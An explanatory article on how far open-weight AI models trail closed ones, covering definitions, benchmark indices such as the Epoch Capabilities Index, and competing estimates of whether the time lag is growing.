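# The capability gap between open and closed AI models, and how to tell when a threshold has been crossed

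## What is being compared

A large language model learns from enormous quantities of text to produce text, including answers to questions, software and commands for other programs. After training a model, a developer can publish it for anyone to download, making it open, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai do with their flagship models. Or it can keep the model closed, running it on its own servers and selling access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in the United States. The open models are good, but the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them were about three months behind the closed models on 3 December 2026.

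Those months matter to a company deciding whether to pay for the better model. They matter more to anyone preparing for a dangerous capability, because a developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers but not to one whose files thousands of people have copied.

### Open and closed models

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. An *open-weight model*, or open model, is one whose weights outsiders can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the same definition. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone may download it, but running it takes a rack of expensive chips. People without one can pay to use the model through a company that hosts it.

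A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's products or paid interface, sometimes through a cloud company. The developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw the model, which it cannot do with a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one such model, Anthropic stores prompts and responses for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, and its safeguards divert many queries about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. Customers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 lost all access to it until Anthropic restored it.

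Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the term overstates how much their developers usually release. Anyone may read, change and pass on the source code of open-source software. The equivalent for a model would be to release the weights, training data and training code under a licence that gives users the same freedom, and few developers of strong models do so. Amazon argues that customers who continue training an open-weight model without its original data risk damaging basic abilities such as following instructions, though it also sells a service meant to solve this problem.

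Licences vary too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything, according to SemiAnalysis. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) explains that certain companies hosting its successor, GLM-5.3, for others must pass a Z.ai security review once their revenue exceeds a set level. Such terms matter legally, but they do not change what a model can do, so a model with downloadable weights counts as open when comparing capability.

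The terms "open" and "closed" describe individual models, since one company can release both kinds. OpenAI, whose best models are closed, released two open ones in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A model can also start out closed and become open later. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and paid interface, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Until then it was, for practical purposes, a closed model. For open models, the dates below therefore give the day or month the weights became public, even if people could use the model earlier.

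| Model | Developer | Open or closed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | Closed | 12 September 2024 (preview); 5 December 2024 (full version) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 20 January 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 24 November 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Open | January 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Open | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, selected users only | Early April 2026 |
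| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 9 June 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open | By 17 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | Late August 2026 (announced 14 August) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open | 4 November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 9 November 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | Open | 1 December 2026 |

The measured gap can change depending on which release date is used for the closed model. Raschka counts DeepSeek-R1 as 130 days behind at release, a count that starts on the day OpenAI released its preview of o1. Counting from the release of the full version of o1 gives 46 days.

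Claude Mythos Preview is hard to place in any such table. The *frontier* is the best score that any publicly available model has reached so far (the closed and open frontiers are the best scores within each group), and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a restricted set of users, according to *Behold Mythos!* Its scores therefore do not move the frontier, although its abilities existed from April. Fable and Mythos have since become one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The version for everybody has strong safeguards, and organisations that want the other version go through a verification process. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag between public models is therefore the minimum time that a capability has existed somewhere before it reaches an open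 model.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs software called a *harness*, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a terminal or a web browser. The model writes a request, such as to run a command, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model indicates that the work is finished or the budget runs out. A model working this way is called an *agent*. Moonshot AI says that Kimi K2.6 can make more than 4,000 tool calls in a row and work for over 12 hours, according to Developments Today's *Kimi K2.6 enters the frontier race with an open-weight pitch*.

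The two best-known harnesses for programming are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither is tied to its maker's models. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon built Ergo to run inside both. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports in its notes that the company tested the model on DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, inside its own Kimi Code harness. The official DeepSWE leaderboard lists Kimi K3 at 67.3 with a different harness, mini-SWE-agent.

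DeepSWE is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, used to compare models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model solves. Even on the same benchmark, two testers can get different scores for one model. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, which tests agents on scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, while Amazon (2026) got 70.2%. A four-point difference between an open and a closed model therefore means little if the two scores come from different companies' tables.

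The choice of benchmark matters far more than the choice of tester. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, 77.9 to 75.2, but scores 35.7 on Terminal-Bench Science, about half of Fable's score. Someone who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that open models had caught up.

A *composite index* combines many benchmarks into one number to get round this. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes several indices. Raschka took his figures from that firm's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. He avoided its better-known Intelligence Index for this purpose because its tests change from version to version. An index gives a steadier picture than any single test, but averaging can hide a large shortfall in one kind of work when there is parity in another.

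### Time lag and score gap

People who say open models are "behind" may mean either of two quantities. The *score gap* is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open model on one date. The *time lag* is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model reaching it. Either quantity can grow while the other shrinks.

Take an invented index on which the best closed model scores 100 on 1 January. The closed frontier rises by 10 points a month until July, slows to 2 points a month for the rest of the year, and then speeds up to 15 points a month. Open developers release a new model on three dates:

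| Date of open release | Best closed score | Best open score | Closed models first reached the open score | Time lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 160 | 140 | 1 May | 2 months | 20 points |
| 1 January, next year | 172 | 162 | 1 August | 5 months | 10 points |
| 1 April, next year | 217 | 187 | 1 February | 2 months | 30 points |

Between July and January the lag more than doubles while the gap halves. A newspaper could defensibly report either that open models were falling behind or that they were catching up. By April the lag is back to two months and the gap has tripled.

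A simple relation connects the columns:

score gap = time lag × average monthly rise of the closed frontier during the lag

That is 2 × 10 = 20 in the July row, 5 × 2 = 10 in the January row, and 2 × 15 = 30 in the April row. For real models, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, since January, which implies that the closed frontier was rising by roughly two points a month. A widening gap in points is therefore weak evidence about open developers alone, because they may have stayed the same number of months behind competitors who sped up.

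The lag has the advantage of depending only on the dates and the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. The gap depends on what a point is worth, and a point near the top of a test may be much harder to gain than one in the middle. The lag's disadvantage is that it grows by a day every day until the next strong open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. Any quoted lag therefore needs a date and a note on whether that is the release date or a later one.

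### Thresholds and step changes

Neither quantity shows what a model is good for. A *threshold* is a level of capability at which a new kind of use becomes worthwhile or a new kind of harm becomes feasible. A *step change* is a large change in what people do with models, or in the harm they can do, after a model crosses a threshold. Scores may rise smoothly throughout. Willison (2026) writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that most new models improve a little on their predecessors, but occasionally one of these small improvements crosses an "invisible line" and makes something work that had not really worked before.

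People often use "jump" in AI to describe different events that need not happen together. The easiest to observe is a jump in scores. Z.ai's reported score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of agents working at a command line, rose from 4.6 for GLM-5.2 to 28.3 for GLM-5.3. The base model did not change, and all the gains came from later training. Despite this sixfold rise, GLM-5.3 still fails more than two-thirds of the tasks, and nobody can tell from the rise alone whether the work has become worth handing over.

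A jump in usefulness shows up in people's working habits. Willison's example is November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 came out and coding agents became reliable enough for daily work, although he judged both models to be incremental improvements. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who removed his code editor from his computer after Opus 4.5 came out because he noticed he hadn't needed it for weeks. Cherny works for the company that sells the model and is hardly a typical user, so his case proves little about programmers in general. Still, a programmer abandoning a tool is more direct evidence of a change in working habits than a benchmark score is.

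A jump in possible harm depends on attackers and defenders as well as on the model, and it may come at a quite different level of reliability from the one an employer needs. An employer wants an agent to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker who can easily check whether a break-in worked may be content with one success in a hundred attempts. A model could therefore become dangerous in some field well before it was reliable enough to be employed there. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The delay is evidence that the company was worried, but only tests of actual attacks and the record of what attackers later did can settle whether the model made new attacks feasible.

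### The questions in dispute

Is the gap between open and closed models widening, and if so, is agentic work the reason? Open models could keep pace on short questions while falling behind on tasks that take hours, and a composite index would show only the combined result. Do benchmarks show a model crossing a threshold as it happens, or do people find out later, from changes in their own habits or from an attack? And what changes when an open model crosses one, given that a closed model will usually have offered the same capability for months, on terms its developer could tighten or withdraw?

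## Computing how many months behind open models are

Before asking whether the lag is growing, one needs a way of computing it that anyone can repeat. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an index whose scores mean the same thing throughout the period.
2. Date each closed model by the day the public could first use it, and each open model by the day its weights appeared.
3. Find the first closed model that scored as high as the open model, or higher.
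4. Subtract the closed model's date from the open model's date.

The last two steps fit on one line, much as yaroslavvb wrote them in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026):

time lag = D − T(S)

Here D is the open model's date, S is its score, and T(S) is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more.

### Choosing an index that holds still

The first step causes the most trouble, because testing firms keep replacing tests that have become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists four new versions of the firm's Intelligence Index in September 2026 alone. In October, version 5.0 removed four tests and added three. Harder tests lower every model's score. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score on the index was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although the models had improved a great deal. An open model's score on a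 newer version of the index therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a closed model's score on an older one.

One remedy is to score every model on the same version of the index. yaroslavvb did this with version 4.1, but its tests are so hard that models from 2023 all score near the bottom, where their order is partly due to chance. He had to remove one small model, Solar Mini, manually because it ranked above clearly stronger models.

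The problem may also affect later models. By his calculation, DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap on his chart. The same procedure gives about three and a half months when applied to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, because the first closed models to score above DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out 105 days before it.

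The other remedy is to estimate each test's difficulty statistically, so that adding a hard test doesn't lower any model's score. The ECI works this way. So does the Progress Index that Raschka used, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*.

### The calculation for 3 December 2026

On that date Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points on the Progress Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones with 337. The lag depends on when a closed model first reached 337, not on Fable 5.2's score. Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 on 1 September, which was 64 days before Kimi's weights appeared on 4 November and 93 days before 3 December.

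Amazon Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo was therefore 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December. It did not change the lag of open models as a group, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already better. Only a release that beats every earlier open model can shorten that lag, and yaroslavvb counted only 23 such releases among 324 open models. Ergo's 175-day figure instead shows how far behind American open models are.

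Between such releases, the best open score and T(S) don't change, so the lag grows daily until a better open model arrives, and then it drops. Moonshot AI's two latest flagship models show this pattern. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind on release, meaning it matched a score that a closed model first reached on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

| Date | Best open model | Closed models first reached its score | Time lag |
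|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 23 April | 95 days |
| 3 November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 23 April | 194 days |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 93 days |

The second row assumes that no other open model had overtaken Kimi K3 by November. If GLM-5.3 or another release had done so, the peak lag would have been lower. If none had, the lag fell by 130 days overnight, from more than six months on 3 November to two months on 4 November. The drop equals the time between the releases of the two closed models that Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched, minus the one day that passed.

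### How the Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale

A benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both score 0% or both score 100%, even if their capabilities differ greatly. No benchmark stays useful for long, so models released two years apart often have few benchmark results in common.

Exam boards solved a similar problem with *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. The simplest version, set out in Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, has one number for the person's ability and one for the question's difficulty, and the two determine the chance of a correct answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI models, and the ECI uses their method. Their formula is:

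score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the date used earlier). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, since more capable models solve gradually more of them.

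The formula can compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose, for example, that two tests each have a slope of 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Middle model | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| New model | Not taken | 50% | 2 |

The middle model scored 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1, because σ(1) is 73%. It scored 27% on the hard test, and σ(−1) is 27%, so that test's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, or 2. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 2. That puts it two units ahead of the old model, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easy test, which it never took.

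Real data contain noise, and the slopes are unknown too, so one model in the middle is not enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. According to Epoch AI, the current version of the ECI uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, each with at least four scores.

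The fit determines only the differences between models, so Epoch AI had to choose where the scale starts and the size of a unit. It did this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 140 means nothing by itself, but ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

Each new batch of results changes the fit, which can also change old scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 147 in its May 2026 table, while GPT-5 scored 150 in both. In the May table, the best closed score rose by about five points between December 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, o3's three-point change equals more than two months of progress. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same edition of the index.

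Unlike the usual practice with exams, the ECI uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence without adding any information. They also accept that no single number captures what a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The predictions still accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, which is good enough for comparing general ability.

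### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI has used the index to estimate the average lag twice. The intervals below are 90% confidence intervals.

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Time lag | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3), reported as 3 | 4 months |
| Score gap | 7 points (0 to 14) | 8 points (7 to 11) |

For the first estimate, Epoch AI drew one line for the best closed score over time and another for the best open score, then measured how much later the open line reached each score and averaged those lags. The interval is wide because the lags varied so much. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months later, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until o1-mini came out.

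For the second estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This estimate averages over days, whereas the first averages over scores. Four months is also well inside the earlier interval, so the increase from three months to four is too small to show by itself that open models have fallen further behind.

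The measured lag depends on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI drew random samples from its benchmark scores, refitted the index to each sample, and compared the two models each time. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

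A small difference in score can become a large difference in time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, with an ECI of 150. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, reached 151.6 in April. Moonshot AI therefore took under six months to catch up with GPT-5 if 148.2 counts as close enough, and more than eight if it doesn't. The interval for Kimi K2.5 alone runs from 145 to 155, so the scores are too imprecise to show which figure is right.

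The lenient rule makes open models look closer to closed ones when the scores are noisy, because noise makes it easier for a weaker model to win 5% of the samples. The strict rule avoids this bias, but it can add months because of a one-point shortfall that may not be real. Someone planning for a dangerous capability could reasonably use four months, since a warning that comes too early does less harm than one that comes too late. Six months is the safer figure for claiming that open models have definitely matched some closed model.

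ECI points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. The best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A seven-point gap in 2023 therefore represented nearly twice as many months as the same gap does now.

### Other choices that move the answer

Using announcement dates can make an open model look ahead of a closed one before anyone outside its developer can download it. Meta took 96 days to publish the weights of Llama 3.1 after announcing it, according to the research firm RedMonk, whose analysis appears in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the closed model it matched, counting from the release of the weights. Counting from the announcement would put it 25 days ahead. RedMonk also found that such delays are generally getting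 longer, so the choice of date matters more than it used to.

Closed models can also have separate announcement and release dates. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Using the earlier date would add 117 days to the lag of any open model that matched it. The right date depends on the question. If the concern is misuse that a developer can't stop, the lag should be measured to the day the open model's weights were released. For a company that only wants cheap access through somebody else's servers, it can be measured to the day the developer began selling that access.

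The lag at release understates how far behind open models are on average, because the lag grows until the next open leader comes out. If each new leader is L days behind at release and the next comes out k days later, the lag grows from L to L + k and averages L + k/2. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 100 days apart, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. If new leaders kept coming out 100 days apart and 64 days behind, the average lag would be 114 days, nearly twice the lag at release.

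These numbers all describe the best open model, which few people can run on their own machines. In a report on open AI by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag is based on models hosted on large servers, so it can apply to a criminal group that rents a cluster but is too low for a hospital that must keep its data on one machine.

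Reasoning effort also affects a model's score. Many models can reason in writing before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning to pay for. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.0 without this reasoning and 142.4 with an allowance of 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The difference is more than half of the seven-point gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI now takes each model's highest score on every benchmark across all its settings, and Artificial Analysis shows the highest-scoring setting on its Progress Index. Using the highest scores is right for measuring what a model can do at its best, but much less useful for a customer who runs a closed model on a cheap setting and wants to know how much quality they would lose by switching to an open one.

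Finally, an index can include only models that somebody has tested. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because strong open models such as MiniMax-M2 did not yet have enough results. The table for May 2026 has no ECI score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April, although yaroslavvb found it only 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag on his chart. Including it would have changed at most the last five weeks of Epoch AI's five-month window. The benchmarks themselves can make the gap look smaller than it is, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

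### The public frontier and the internal frontier

The public lag is a minimum, because developers have their models before they release them, sometimes for months. The *internal frontier*, the best capability that exists anywhere, including inside companies, is therefore at least as high as the public frontier. Epoch AI notes that leading developers may hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

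For any one capability the correction is simple:

time from first existence to open weights = time held back + public time lag

Outsiders rarely know how long a company held a model back, but Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough calculation because selected users had it two months before Claude Fable 5 came out. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least 323 on the Progress Index, the level at which Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5, then Ergo was nearly eight months behind the first known model of that strength, instead of just under six. That would still be a minimum, because Anthropic must have finished training Mythos Preview before anyone outside could use it.

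Open developers hold models back too. Moonshot AI was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, and it had the model internally before that. The gap between American and Chinese companies' internal models could therefore be longer or shorter than the public lag, and release dates alone are not enough to determine which.

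## Telling whether the lag is growing

Around the start of June 2026, three analysts calculated how the lag had changed and got different answers. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026), a study on the forum LessWrong, found that the lag had been growing since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. yaroslavvb found that it had shrunk from almost 10 months to between 2 and 3.5 months since DeepSeek-V3, which came out less than a month before R1. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) found that the average lag had hardly changed. All three analysts subtracted release dates in much the same way but used different tests.

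### Public and private tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, including a developer preparing training data, while the owner of a private benchmark withholds them. Ihle, who runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, compared nine public tests with eight private ones. On each test he set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, he counted how many months after the first closed model the first open model crossed it.

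About 110 crossings passed his checks. By May 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The lag on both sets was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no tests, which makes the growth more credible, though many of the same models produced the crossings in both.

No benchmark has tested every model, so Ihle had to decide which crossings to trust. He rejected a threshold if some untested model would probably have crossed it first and changed the lag significantly. If the same two models were paired at several thresholds on one benchmark, he counted the pair once. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and Ihle changed its judgements only to include crossings it had rejected.

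He also left out thresholds that no open model has reached yet. This keeps the latest figure comparable with earlier ones, but if open developers stopped releasing models, no open model would cross a new threshold and his chart would show no growth, even though the lag would be growing.

One commenter asked how Kimi K2.5 could account for a ten-month lag on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, when Grok 4 had outscored it and was only about six months older. Ihle replied that an open model closes the gap at every threshold it crosses, including older gaps at lower scores. They then discussed what would happen if DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 40% or 52% on the same test. It would count as five months behind at the highest thresholds and eight or nine at lower ones, while the formula D − T(S) would give only the five months. Ihle's figures are longer than Epoch AI's four-month average partly because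 he counts differently. His counting method can't explain the difference between his results on public and private tests, since he used it for both.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a similar difference for a single model. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed itself to those tests before seeing the results, which include these:

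| Test | Access to questions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

*Contamination*, where a model trains on a test's questions or close copies of them and so scores higher than its ability warrants, would produce this pattern. But the private tests in the table are also harder and cover different skills, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to that alone.

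Ihle suggested another possible cause. To protect private questions, some testers run open Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty installations can lower the scores. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because CAISI ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own cloud servers, reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, and still found an eight-month lag.

Other flaws could make the private lag look too long. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of Ihle's private tests, and has access to most of its problems. Developers of closed models also receive the ARC-AGI questions on their own servers whenever someone tests their models. Testers run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. Ihle nevertheless suspects that the lag is longer on real work than on any of these tests, because developers train on tasks that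 are easy to grade automatically, and benchmarks mostly contain such tasks.

CAISI's chart also shows the American lead widening over time. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that the size of the gap is due to three tests: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and a hacking test for which CAISI ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest. They point out that the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1. They are right that a trend based on three tests is fragile. But DeepSeek had the least chance to train for ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, so discarding them would remove the best evidence against contamination.

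Such a trend is hard to extend when the tests change. In its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But CAISI had by then dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its results and added a new hacking test, so the change from eight months to six is not clear evidence that the lag shrank.

### Averages that hide opposite movements

Dborin, the founder of Doubleword, started with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin then repeated the calculation on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. The average lag stayed flat at just under five months throughout, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks rose moderately.

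If all 18 counted equally throughout, a fall of about 13 months in the coding lag would cancel out an average rise of less than a month in each of the other 17. The flat average could mislead both a software company and a chemistry laboratory, since open models have nearly caught up in coding, the company's main use, and may be falling further behind in the laboratory's.

This also helps explain why the lag shrinks on yaroslavvb's chart, which uses version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. Agentic and coding tests make up 58% of that version by weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Haselhorst's similar chart, which uses the ECI, does not show the sharp recent fall in the lag.

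Kimi K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score, counting from Moonshot AI's announcement on 16 July. Counting from the release of the weights 11 days later gives about 1.6 to 2 months and 4.7 to 5.7 months. Raschka's estimate of 95 days (about 3 months), from the Progress Index, falls in between. The gap between Chinese and American models is also narrowing on the Intelligence Index but not on the ECI.

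The ECI measures general ability better, because it weights tests by how well they separate models. Someone choosing a coding model should look at the lag on coding tests, preferably private ones, and ignore the average.

### Mozilla's score gaps

Mozilla measures the gap in scores rather than time. According to Business Standard, its report puts closed models' average lead across leading benchmarks at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, close to zero in February 2025 and 3.3 most recently.

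The figures 0.5 and 3.3 also appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but there they are relative differences in ratings on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The previous edition gives 8.04% for January 2024, also from Arena. Mozilla's series therefore almost certainly comes from Arena votes alone.

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503, 49 points above the best open model, GLM-5, at 1,454. Tunguz (2026) explains that a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the votes. By the same formula, a 49-point lead means winning about 57%. Expressing the lead as a percentage of GLM-5's rating isn't useful, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce that percentage from about 3.4% to 2% without changing any votes.

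Winning votes in a chat also requires different abilities from finishing a long task. According to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, the best closed model in the same Mozilla report scores 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the best open one 67.9%. Mozilla campaigns for open models and urges readers in its announcement to be "owners, not renters". It also says there that open models are no longer playing catch-up, but its own series shows the gap reopening after February 2025.

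Even the gap's low point is uncertain. Stanford HAI put the February 2025 gap at 1.70% in its 2025 edition, but its 2026 edition shows DeepSeek-R1 five points, or 0.4%, behind the best American model that month. Comparing the 2025 edition's figure for February 2025 with the 2026 edition's latest figure would therefore understate how much the gap has grown.

### Does the gap reopen in each era?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), argues against drawing a single trend line. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead. Its competitors then work out what it did, sometimes by training on its model's outputs, and close the gap.

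To test this, they chose separate benchmarks for each era, scaled the scores so that the best result on each benchmark was 100, and averaged them. The first open contender was 35.8 points behind in the early-scaling era and 12.1 points behind in the reasoning era. They then measured how long open models took to match each era's first closed model, and concluded that this time halves from one era to the next.

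| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

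The halving depends on which models are compared. Ihle and Raschka both treat the original DeepSeek-R1, released 4.3 months after o1-preview, as its match. The lags would then be 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, a large fall followed by a slight rise. For the agent era, Cloutier and colleagues start from Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests and took open models six months to pass.

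The first closed model of an era also doesn't stay at the frontier for long. OpenAI had already released o3 by the time R1-0528 matched o1-preview. Dividing each catch-up time in the table by the average time between closed releases gives 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Open models now match a given closed model much sooner, but closed companies still release about as many new models in the meantime.

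The dates only partly fit the argument. If the gap opens at the start of an era, it should have been wide in the months after September 2024. yaroslavvb's estimate of the lag did peak that December, but Ihle's was at its lowest the following January, and R1 was almost level with the best American model on Arena in February. The third era fits better, since Tunguz reads the Arena ratings as showing near parity for almost a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and later Claude Fable 5 pulled ahead.

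Independent evidence also suggests that something changed in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. scaling01 accepts this break in the trend but considers a second one in November 2025 more debatable.

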